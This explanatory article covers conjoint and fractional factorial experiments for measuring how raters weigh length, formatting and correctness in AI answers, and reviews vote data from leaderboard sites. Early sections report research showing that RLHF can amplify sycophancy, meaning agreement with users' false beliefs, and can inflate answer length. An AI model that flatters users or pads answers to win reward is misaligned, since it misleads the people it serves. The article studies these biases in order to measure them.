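# Factorial experiments on how raters weigh length, formatting and substance in AI answers

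## What does it mean for raters to reward presentation over substance?

Companies train and rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgement. A person called a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The records of these choices are called preference data. Raters' choices may depend on how an answer looks as well as on whether it is right. Researchers can measure how much each matters using conjoint analysis, a method best known from marketing research.

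Suppose someone asks whether water boils at a higher or lower temperature on a mountain than at the coast. One answer correctly says, in two sentences, that it boils at a lower temperature because air pressure falls with altitude, and that the boiling point at 3,000 metres is about 90 °C. A rater instead picks a 120-word answer with a bold heading and four bullet points on pressure, altitude, heat and cooking times, even though it wrongly concludes that water boils at a higher temperature on the mountain.

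On its own, that vote supports almost no conclusion. The rater may not have known the physics and may have taken the bullet points as a sign that the writer did. The rater may also have spotted the mistake but forgiven it because the cooking times were useful, or may have been tired and clicked on whichever answer looked like it took more work to write. The two answers differ in length, layout, coverage and correctness, and the rater voted on all of these together.

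### From votes to a trained model

Each record in preference data holds a question, two answers and a label showing which answer the rater preferred. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) object in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that this format discards most of what went into the judgement, because it reduces a preference shaped by several features of an answer to a single binary label.

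Developers use these labels to fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and returns one number, the score. The usual bridge between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the chance that answer A beats answer B equal to the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

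Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the differences between its scores make the recorded votes as likely as possible.

The formula can also convert votes into scores. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the score gap that matches their choices is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. A well-fitted reward model will therefore score the longer answer about 0.2 higher. The fitting procedure does not distinguish an increase due to length from one due to accuracy.

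The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the idealised end point of that process, in which training reweights the starting model's answers by their scores:

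new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly training pushes the model toward higher-scoring answers. Suppose the starting model writes long answers half the time, and the reward model gives them the extra 0.2 but otherwise scores long and short answers alike. With β at 1, long answers make up 55% of the output, the same rate at which raters prefer them. The share rises to 73% with β at 5 and 88% with β at 10. The raters' preference is the same in all three cases, but the trained model exceeds it at the higher values because training maximises a score rather than matching the proportions in which people voted.

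Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(β × score) among the answers the starting model already gives. If the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, the change is small. It also isn't enough for raters to prefer the behaviour in most comparisons. Under gentle training, the effect depends on the average of the log-odds, so a small preference can be enough if it is consistent, but a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, nine comparisons that long answers win with 55% of the vote contribute about +1.8 in total, while one in which they get only 5% contributes −2.9.

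The researchers tested for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer from increasingly large samples made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so this kind of selection does not inherently favour bad behaviour.

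*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that under a standard RLHF procedure, the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments) on a benchmark of chat questions. With a reward rescaled to discourage padding, the average ended at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. So most of the extra text did little for quality. The comparison doesn't show how much of the reward's bias towards length came from human raters, which would take a rater experiment to measure.

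Repeated rounds of training can make the problem worse. In many current training schemes, the model writes new answers, an automated scorer labels them, and the labelled answers become the next round's training data. Kim and colleagues tracked the features of the preferred answers (conciseness, format, vividness and so on) and found that the mix drifted further from the original human data as the rounds went on.

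### When is an attribute spurious?

A surface attribute describes how an answer is presented, such as its length, formatting, hedging or confidence of tone. A substantive attribute is a property the task is about, such as correctness or completeness. A surface attribute is spurious when it affects raters' judgements without making the answer better for the task.

Whether a presentational feature improves an answer depends on the question. A numbered list helps someone following a recipe find their place again after looking up from the pan, but it adds nothing to an answer about the boiling point of water and would be badly out of place in a letter of condolence. Similarly, "probably" is informative in a weather forecast, where the evidence is uncertain, but not in front of the sum of two and two. Length is the hardest case because longer answers often do contain more, so part of raters' apparent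 preference for length may be a reasonable preference for completeness.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formalize the same idea in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Let R be the true quality of an answer, not the score a reward model assigns. A feature is spurious if the expected value of R does not depend on it once the question and every other feature of the answer are held fixed. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on both R and the collection of questions and answers used to calculate the expectation. For example, a numbered list can be spurious in answers to trivia questions but relevant in recipes. Lamparth and colleagues accept that where length correlates with quality in the collection, their test may class length as relevant, even if raters reward it more than it deserves.

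*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that a workable target can be narrow. Its length test uses grade-school mathematics problems, whose correct answers can range from almost nothing to several hundred words. The aim is for length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, not for the reward model to ignore length everywhere. Researchers can measure a preference without a standard of this kind, but they need one to call the preference an error.

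### Inferring weights from choices

The qualities raters say they value can differ from those they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of several attributes of AI answers, then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average, they rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100 and helpfulness at 89.6. But among answers to the same question, the feature most strongly associated with scores was length, which the survey had not mentioned. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.69 points for an answer one standard deviation more relevant to the question. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The density of names and numbers in the text,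 a crude measure of factual content, had almost no such association.

Participants seem to have had some insight into their own preferences. Those who gave an attribute high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, and those whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores. People asked directly about length might therefore answer fairly honestly. But a list of priorities doesn't show how much extra length makes up for a given loss of accuracy. The PRISM scores don't show this either, because nobody had independently checked which answers were correct, and longer answers may have deserved some of their higher scores. Chen and colleagues call for a controlled follow-up that varies such properties independently.

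Conjoint analysis is a family of methods for doing this. It comes from mathematical psychology, where R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 how an ordering of combinations could yield numerical values for their components. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea into marketing in 1971. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) illustrates it with a study of credit cards that varied 12 attributes, including the annual price, the cash rebate and the baggage insurance. There were 186,624 possible cards. The researchers selected 64 of them, each a profile (one combination of attribute levels), and asked each respondent to consider only eight. Respondents don't have to explain how much each attribute matters. An analyst uses their judgements of the profiles to estimate a part-worth for every level, which is its contribution to how much people like the whole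 card. Adding up the part-worths gives a predicted appeal for any card, including the 186,560 that nobody saw.

Political scientists began using the method seriously much later. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) recast it as a randomised experiment with many treatments at once, so that analysts need not make strong assumptions about how people combine attributes. In *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019), 503 online respondents each saw 15 pairs of hypothetical Democratic candidates for the 2020 presidential election and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers randomised each candidate's age, occupation, health-care policy and seven other attributes. Because age was random, the difference in how often respondents chose 45-year-olds and 77-year-olds measures the effect of age itself, averaged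 over the candidates' other attributes. Bansak and colleagues also cite early evidence that respondents are less guarded about a sensitive attribute when it appears among many others. This could matter for raters who are reluctant to admit that bullet points sway them.

With AI answers, the options are texts that the researcher writes to fit a profile, such as "100 words, bulleted, confident, wrong". The rater sees only the answer, not the list of attributes. Green and colleagues report a similar practice in marketing, where researchers also have people judge actual prototypes of foods and fragrances made to an experimental design. The choice task, the varying of attributes by design and the estimation of weights are all established practice. The adaptation is to write AI answers to fit each profile, and no published study appears to have done this with human raters on a full set of attributes.

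Such an experiment aims at three quantities, and a simple version of the score shows where each one sits:

score = a × long + b × bulleted + c × correct + d × (long and correct)

Each term after a weight is 1 if the answer has that property and 0 if it does not. The weights a and b measure the effect of surface attributes and are meaningful mainly in comparison with c, the weight of correctness. Suppose, leaving d at zero for now, that length and bullets have weights of 0.2 each and correctness has a weight of 0.85, so that a right answer beats an otherwise identical wrong one 70% of the time. The short, correct answer about boiling water then scores 0.45 higher than the long, bulleted, wrong one, but 39% of votes still go to the wrong answer. If raters ignored presentation, that figure would be 30%. Votes like the one on the mountain question would be common even among raters who value correctness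 four times as much as length. In the strict sense, raters reward presentation over substance only when the surface weights together exceed c and the wrong answer wins more often than not.

The remaining quantity, d, is the change in the weight of length when the answer is correct. Length has weight a for wrong answers and a + d for correct ones. A positive d would fit raters who like a correct answer better when it comes with a fuller explanation. A negative d would mean that extra length helps wrong answers more than correct ones, as it might if length makes errors harder to see. Raters could prefer longer answers on average in either case. An experiment that shows raters only a fraction of the possible combinations can estimate d only if its designer planned for it.

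## Why can't existing votes answer the question?

Large collections of votes on AI answers are already public, and a computer can count the words and bullet points in every answer. Several groups have tried to estimate the weights from these votes without running an experiment. They found that presentation is correlated with winning, but their estimates don't show how much of that correlation is causal.

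### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

Much of this work follows the example of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Its leaderboard came from a Bradley-Terry model with one strength, β, for each language model. In 2024 its operators, a group called LMSYS, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method they adopted, called style control:

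P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature of style, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates the γs and βs together, so each β should reflect a model's strength with the effect of style removed. LMSYS used four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. It divided each difference by the total for the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

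Length had a weight of 0.249, so if two models were equally strong, the longer answer would have a 56% chance of winning when the normalised length difference was one unit. Lists, headers and bold text had weights of only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression on the same votes, though, the weight of lists was 0.111, more than three times as large. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the weight of lists then included some of the effect of length.

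LMSYS warned that the regression might be missing other variables too, such as whether an answer includes a step-by-step explanation. On a reasoning question, that can make the answer both longer and better. LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which later added emoji and emotional tone to the regression, includes the same warning.

### How much is bold text worth?

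The most detailed analysis of this kind uses votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, started from 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. They measured the text each voter could see when voting, and compared 116 models.

Each figure below is the change in the odds of winning that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in a feature. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 27% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. All three columns account for which model wrote each answer.

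| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column covers only the 127,092 votes for which the researchers could compute every language measure. Within that smaller sample, the figure for bold text falls from +20.4% (formatting only) to +11.0%. The final estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero.

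Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that a list helps an answer win, while someone who saw only the last would conclude that it probably doesn't. Both columns describe the voting accurately, but they make different comparisons. The first compares answers with more and fewer list items regardless of what else differs, while the last tries to compare answers that otherwise match on bold text, headers, length, vocabulary and other features.

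The features in existing votes rise and fall together, a problem called collinearity, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. In the extreme case, suppose every long answer on a site has bullets, every short answer is plain, and long answers beat short ones 60% of the time. The weights of length and bullets must then add up to about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Weights of 0.4 for length and 0 for bullets fit the votes as well as 0 for length and 0.4 for bullets, or 0.6 for length and −0.2 for bullets. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require votes on long plain answers or short bulleted ones.

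Real collections contain some long plain answers and short bulleted ones, and with enough votes the estimates become reasonably precise. But those estimates then depend heavily on the unusual answers, which may be unusual for a reason. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), on another voting site, mentions that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers when Scale AI called them through the API. A long plain answer on that site may well have come from one of these two models, and a short bulleted one may have come from a user who asked for a list.

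Collinearity also affects reward models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of completeness and conciseness. Few answers have both, so it is hard to learn from votes how people trade one against the other. They also ran a test with simulated votes that depended one quarter on an answer's truthfulness and three quarters on how well it followed instructions. In one training set, the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset they drew on. The reward model trained on this set correctly predicted 67.8% of votes on new pairs of the same kind, but only 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative, a drop that a developer who tested only on familiar data would hardly notice. A reward model trained on data with no correlation correctly predicted 64.5% of votes on pairs with a negative correlation.

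### What nobody measured

The figure for bold text dropped from +27.0% to +19.0% because the higher figure included some of the effect of headers, lists and other features. The researchers could see this only because they had counted those features. They had no record of whether the answers were correct, so they could not separate out the effect of correctness in the same way.

Suppose raters don't care about length, and a correct answer beats a wrong one 70% of the time. If long answers on the site are correct 70% of the time and short ones only 50%, long answers will win 54% of their matches against short ones. Without a record of correctness, that looks almost the same as the 55% produced by a modest preference for length. Unlike collinearity, this problem doesn't shrink as votes accumulate, because more votes would make the 54% more precise without showing whether length or correctness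 caused it.

The β terms help with part of this. When Zilinskas and colleagues left them out of the full regression, the figure for bold text was +29.1% rather than +11.0%, so much of the raw pattern came from differences between models. But β is a single number for each model, so it can't reflect that a model may write a fuller, better organised answer on a subject it knows well than on one it doesn't.

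Scale AI ran a similar regression and found that answers won more often when they were longer, more heavily formatted or slower to load. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously read the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured variable could be responsible. I doubt many people enjoy waiting, and the model may have worked longer on the slower answers. If this kind of regression can make it look as though users prefer slow answers, its estimate for length deserves some suspicion too.

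Another complication is that the people who vote on these sites also wrote the questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, get detailed answers full of jargon, and like them because of their own expertise. The votes would then suggest a general taste for detail that other users may not share. Arena found a similar problem with tone. Answers that a language model classed as "very negative" beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had typed requests such as "Roast me".

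Users also decide how long to continue a conversation. On Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in votes cast after one question, but only 7.4% higher odds in votes cast after several. People may look past formatting once they have read more, or those who continue a conversation may have different questions and tastes.

A single weight can also mask opposite tendencies in different types of request. Code blocks appear to make almost no difference on Compar:IA overall, but they were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. The exact figures are uncertain because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with simple keyword rules that nobody has validated. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard because style had different effects there, according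 to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### Removing length can remove completeness

Adding more variables to a regression doesn't always improve it. Longer answers are often more complete, so a regression that includes length but not completeness will attribute to length some of the wins that were due to completeness. The adjusted ranking will then underrate a model that regularly writes complete answers.

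The full adjustment on Compar:IA moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, which uses different data and a different adjustment, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first. First place may seem more believable mainly because of what other evaluations have led people to expect.

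Zilinskas and colleagues therefore checked the rankings against seven measures of capability that don't depend on votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the unadjusted ranking was 0.717. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven measures, and the full adjustment lowered it on six.

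All of these differences could be due to chance, so the adjustment may not have made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that it made the ranking better. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3, which is missing from the Epoch index, and it relies on tests of science, mathematics and coding, which are an imperfect guide to which model gives the most useful answer to an everyday question in French. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which seems right as long as nobody labels the adjusted one "quality".

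### Measuring substance as well

Two earlier studies tried to account for unmeasured quality by having a language model read the answers and record what was good or bad about them.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, studied human votes that OpenAI had collected on 5,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. They used GPT-4 to check each summary for properties such as clarity and invented facts. When voters preferred one summary, every property found only in that summary counted as beating every property found only in the other. In the resulting ranking, keeping to the purpose of the original post came first, having no invented facts came seventh, being very long came eighth, and having many invented facts came last.

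Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their counting rule is a strong assumption. If a rater chose the long, wrong answer about boiling water in spite of its conclusion, the rule would still count a win for that conclusion. The rule also can't separate the effects of properties that occur together. Short summaries tended to cover little of the original post, so the rule often counted a loss for brevity that poor coverage may have caused.

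Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, came closer to the weights that a conjoint experiment would measure. They took about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena and compared the answers on 29 properties, nearly all of them graded by GPT-4-Turbo. For each type of question, they fitted one regression with all the properties together. They read each weight as the chance that people prefer an answer that does better on that property, all else being equal. This chance averaged 63% for fewer severe errors, 52% for fewer moderate errors and 49% for fewer minor ones. They concluded that people are not very sensitive to errors.

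That may be true, but "all else" covers only the other 28 properties. The regression doesn't account for which model wrote the answer, and people may have missed the errors rather than forgiven them. Errors are also harder to measure than length because finding them takes judgement, and human checkers agreed with only 85% of the errors that GPT-4-Turbo reported. Random mistakes in a variable usually pull its estimated weight towards zero, so a regression with accurate word counts and unreliable error counts will tend to understate the weight of correctness relative to length.

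The study also found that people disliked answers that admitted their limits. Such answers often fail to provide what the user asked for, so it's hard to know whether voters disliked the admission or the missing help. Finally, Li and colleagues note that their method assumes each property acts independently, so it could not detect, for example, whether extra length helps wrong answers more than correct ones.

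People's choices have also been hard to explain in HUMAINE, a larger and more recent study in which people talk to two anonymous models and then compare them. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs the study. *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026. Using length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from an LLM judge, Prolific could predict about 66% of the choices, against 50% for guessing. Asking an LLM judge to read both conversations and predict the winner changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point.

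Some or all of the other 34% may come from variation in the choices themselves rather than from a hidden property. If a correct answer beats an otherwise identical wrong one 70% of the time, someone who knows which answer is correct and how much raters care about correctness will still predict only 70% of the votes. To find out how much of the 34% is variation of this kind, Prolific would have to show the same people the same comparisons twice, which it plans to do.

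HUMAINE's results on length also differ from those of the other sites. Its wordier answers were slightly less likely to win, with odds about 4% lower per standard deviation after accounting for model strength. On Compar:IA the odds were 8.3% higher in the full regression, and on Chatbot Arena length was the dominant feature of style. The sites differ in their users, models, questions and statistical controls, and any of these could explain the different results. People on HUMAINE could still have liked length if the longer answers happened to be slightly worse in other ways, because the two effects could cancel out. Prolific therefore goes too far in calling length an "exonerated suspect".

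### What random assignment would fix

In an experiment, the researcher randomly decides which answers are long, which have bullets and which contain an error. Long plain answers can then be as common as long bulleted ones, so the weights of length and bullets can be estimated separately. Long answers are also correct as often as short ones. In the earlier example, where raters cared only about correctness, long answers would win 50% of the time instead of 54%. Experts and novices would see the same mix of answers, and a rater's choice of question would not affect which version they saw.

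Random assignment doesn't determine what fills the extra 50 words of a "long" answer, however. If the writer adds a useful fact every time, the long answers will be more complete as well as longer, and randomisation can't separate the two. Such an experiment also doesn't show why people prefer bullets. They may find them easier to read, or take them as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

The results may not carry over to other questions, raters or lengths. On Compar:IA, extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. An experiment that compared 50 words with 100 could find a strong preference for length that mostly disappears by 500 words.

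## How is a conjoint experiment on model answers designed?

The designer has to choose which attributes will vary, which levels each one can take, and which profiles raters will compare. An experiment on the boiling-water question could vary four attributes with two levels each:

| Attribute | + | − |
|---|---|---|
| A: correctness | says water boils at a lower temperature on the mountain | says it boils at a higher temperature |
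| B: length | 100 words | 50 words |
| C: formatting | a bold phrase and bullet points | a plain paragraph |
| D: tone | confident | hedged ("I think", "probably") |

Four attributes with two levels each make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles. A full factorial design uses all 16, so each level appears in half the answers and no attribute is correlated with any other.

Writing and checking 16 answers is manageable for one question, but an experiment on 24 questions would need 384.

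### Eight profiles instead of sixteen

A fractional factorial design uses only a chosen subset of the profiles. David Finney introduced such designs in 1945, and they are now common in industry (Lin and Stufken, *Orthogonal Arrays*, 2025). To halve a four-attribute design, researchers usually code each attribute's two levels as +1 and −1, list all eight combinations of A, B and C, and set D to the product ABC. An answer that is correct (A = +1), long (B = +1) and plain (C = −1) then has D = −1, so it must be hedged.

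| Profile (A, B, C, D) | Answer | AB | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+,+,+,+) | correct, long, formatted, confident | + | + |
| (+,+,−,−) | correct, long, plain, hedged | + | + |
| (+,−,+,−) | correct, short, formatted, hedged | − | − |
| (+,−,−,+) | correct, short, plain, confident | − | − |
| (−,+,+,−) | wrong, long, formatted, hedged | − | − |
| (−,+,−,+) | wrong, long, plain, confident | − | − |
| (−,−,+,+) | wrong, short, formatted, confident | + | + |
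| (−,−,−,−) | wrong, short, plain, hedged | + | + |

Each level still appears in four of the eight answers, and any two attributes are still uncorrelated. The drawback is that the last two columns, AB and CD, are identical. Correctness and length interact if extra length is worth more or less in a correct answer than in a wrong one. If raters scored each answer separately, an analyst would look for this interaction by comparing the average score where AB is + with the average where AB is −. But because the columns match, the same comparison also picks up any interaction between formatting and tone. The two interactions are aliases, meaning the design can estimate only their sum.

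Every alias follows from D = ABC. Multiplying both sides by D gives the design's defining relation, I = ABCD, where I is a column of +1s because any column times itself is +1 throughout. Multiplying this relation by AB gives AB = CD, and multiplying it by AC and AD gives AC = BD and AD = BC. Multiplying it by each single letter gives A = BCD, B = ACD, C = ABD and D = ABC, so the estimated effect of each attribute includes the interaction of the other three. Designers usually accept this because they expect three-way interactions to be small.

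The resolution of a design describes how badly its effects mix. Lin and Stufken, following Box and Hunter (1961), say a design has resolution R if no effect involving c attributes is aliased with another effect involving fewer than R − c. For designs built this way, R is the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation. ABCD has four letters, so the eight-profile design has resolution IV. Its main effects (the effects of single attributes) are not mixed with each other or with two-way interactions, but two-way interactions are mixed among themselves. Resolution III is much worse because main effects can be mixed with two-way interactions.

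If tone turns out not to matter, either alone or in combination with the other attributes, the eight profiles form a full factorial design for correctness, length and formatting, with no aliases among the effects of those three. The same is true if any other single attribute turns out not to matter.

### Mirror pairs

To produce preference data, raters choose between answers rather than score each one separately, so the designer must also decide which answers to show together. The eight profiles form four mirror pairs, in which the two answers differ on every attribute.

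To see what a choice within a mirror pair can reveal, write an answer's score as

score = ½ (w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C + w_D·D + w_AB·AB + w_AC·AC + …)

Here w_A is the increase in score when a wrong answer becomes correct, averaged over the other attributes. The interaction weight w_AB means that extra length is worth w_B + w_AB in a correct answer and w_B − w_AB in a wrong one. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. Between mirror images, A becomes −A and B becomes −B, but (−A)(−B) is still AB. Both scores therefore contain the same AB term, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The same happens to every other two-way interaction:

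| Correct answer | Its mirror image | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| (+,+,+,+) | (−,−,−,−) | w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D |
| (+,+,−,−) | (−,−,+,+) | w_A + w_B − w_C − w_D |
| (+,−,+,−) | (−,+,−,+) | w_A − w_B + w_C − w_D |
| (+,−,−,+) | (−,+,+,−) | w_A − w_B − w_C + w_D |

The average of the four differences is w_A. Adding the first two, subtracting the last two and dividing by four gives w_B, and similar sums give the other weights. A three-way product does change sign between mirror images, so the three-way aliases remain.

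The cancellation protects the main effects, but it also hides whether the value of length depends on correctness, which a safety researcher would want to know. For one hypothetical group of raters, correctness is worth 0.85 and length 0.2, regardless of the other attributes. For a second group, extra length is worth 0.5 in a wrong answer and −0.1 in a correct one, and correctness is worth 1.15 between short answers but 0.55 between long ones. With formatting and tone set aside, both groups prefer a long correct answer to a short wrong one by 1.05, and a short correct answer to a long wrong one by 0.65. The two groups would therefore give the same results on mirror pairs, even though the second group's votes would reward a model for padding wrong answers but not correct ones.

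An interaction affects a choice only if exactly one of its two attributes differs between the answers. The eight profiles form 28 possible pairs, of which four are mirror pairs and 24 differ on exactly two attributes. A designer might pair the long formatted answer with the short plain one, once where both are correct and confident and once where both are wrong and hedged. If raters favour the long formatted answer more strongly in one case, at least one interaction is present. But four interactions contribute to that result, so the designer can't tell whether length is what helps the wrong answers.

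The cleanest test of the interaction between correctness and length changes only length, within one pair of correct answers and one pair of wrong answers. This requires new answers, because no two of the eight profiles differ on only one attribute. The eight already include a short correct answer and a long wrong one that are both plain and confident. Adding a long correct answer (+,+,−,+) and a short wrong one (−,−,−,+) completes both pairs. Ten answers per question, or 240 for 24 questions, are then enough to estimate the four main effects and the interaction. The interaction estimate would apply only to plain, confident answers, but that limitation seems acceptable because this design needs 144 fewer answers than the full one.

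### One attribute too many

After halving the number of answers to write, a designer may want to add a fifth attribute, citations, without adding profiles. One way is the rule E = AB, which gives citations to the correct long answers and the wrong short ones. Lin and Stufken use the same rule to add an attribute in one of their examples, and warn that the resulting estimates are valid only if the interactions mixed into them are negligible.

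Suppose raters score each answer out of 100 and ignore citations. Wrong answers average 40 at either length, short correct answers average 60, and long correct answers average 70. Answers with citations then average 55, midway between 70 for the long correct answers and 40 for the wrong ones. Answers without citations average 50, midway between 60 for the short correct answers and 40 for the wrong ones. This five-point difference comes from the interaction between correctness and length, since extra length helps only correct answers, but it looks like an effect of citations. Adding raters would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

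The same design fails in a different way in a choice task built from mirror pairs. AB has the same sign in both answers of a mirror pair, so either both answers have citations or neither does, and the votes contain no information about citations.

Setting E = AB makes the defining relation I = ABCD = ABE = CDE, and the three-letter terms reduce the resolution to III. Using 16 profiles and setting E = ABCD would raise the resolution to V. If raters score answers separately, no main effect or two-way interaction would then be confounded with another.

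The choice of profiles matters as well as their number. Lin and Stufken's example fits seven attributes into 16 profiles instead of the 128 in the full design, but it has resolution III, which means that some main effects are confounded with two-way interactions. Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* that a better-chosen set of 16 can keep the main effects of all seven attributes free of two-way interactions.

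### A fixed fraction or random profiles?

Political scientists mostly avoid these calculations by having a computer randomly draw the level of each attribute for each profile, so they don't have to assume any interaction is zero. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to the small, systematically chosen subsets of profiles that were standard in marketing. Researchers use it to estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes level, taken over the other attributes.

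Randomisation works well for tables of facts about imaginary politicians because software can fill in a new table instantly. The 2020 candidate experiment by Bansak and colleagues had more than 200,000 possible profiles and showed respondents 15,090. With AI answers, someone has to produce and check a text for every profile that might come up, so the running example needs 16 texts for each question.

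Random pairs also use votes less efficiently. Two randomly drawn answers have the same correctness half the time, and a choice between two correct answers provides little information about how much raters value correctness. In a mirror pair, every vote helps estimate all four main effects. When the differences in score are modest, random pairing needs roughly twice as many votes to estimate those effects equally well. But it produces every combination and every kind of pair, including some that reveal unexpected interactions.

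Yu and colleagues report a larger advantage for fixed designs. In their simulation, a balanced design estimated two effects with a mean squared error of 0.0080, compared with 0.0257 under complete randomisation. Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of treatment values rather than from balance. The balanced design used only the two extreme values of each treatment, while the random one drew values from anywhere in between. Values spread evenly over a range provide a third as much information per observation as values at its ends, so this difference alone would roughly triple the error.

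Fixed designs are also vulnerable to lost profiles. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a fractional design for AI pipelines that look up documents before answering. A computer had selected 242 configurations to give precise estimates, but because of rate limits and database problems, the researchers ran only 167. They could still estimate the main effects and 28 two-way interactions, but lost one of the four levels of an attribute. Losing profiles does more damage in an eight-profile design, where one unusable answer eliminates a mirror pair and leaves three equations for four weights.

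The two approaches can be combined. A random half of the questions could use the eight profiles with D = ABC, and the rest could use the other eight, which have D = −ABC. Each question would still need only eight answers, but the experiment would cover all 16 profiles. The estimated effect of tone would have the three-way interaction added to it in the first half and subtracted from it in the second, so averaging the two estimates would cancel the interaction. If raters also scored the answers separately, the same averaging would separate AB from CD. This is standard design theory, but applying it to AI answers is an adaptation.

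With any design, the average depends on the mix of answers. Bansak and colleagues stress that an AMCE can change when the other attributes follow a different distribution. In the second group of raters above, extra length was worth 0.5 in wrong answers and −0.1 in correct ones. If half the answers in the experiment are wrong, the average is 0.2. If only one in ten is wrong in the preference data, as might be the case for a good model, the average is −0.04. The same raters would then appear to like length in the experiment and slightly dislike it in the preference data. Hainmueller and colleagues note that analysts can recalculate the average for a more realistic mix, provided the experiment included every combination in that mix.

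### Choosing the levels

Each weight applies to a particular pair of levels, so a designer can make length look important by using a wider range of lengths. Researchers call this the range effect. Hainmueller and colleagues mention it alongside the number-of-levels effect, in which an attribute appears more important when it has more levels.

The levels should therefore come from the preference data that the experiment is meant to explain. The median answer in PRISM had 57 words, according to Chen and colleagues, so lengths of 50 and 100 words would be reasonable for studying that dataset, though many current models write several hundred words by default. The levels of correctness need the same care, because "wrong" could mean a reversed conclusion or a slightly inaccurate date. In the Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier, severe errors were associated with losing, but minor ones were not.

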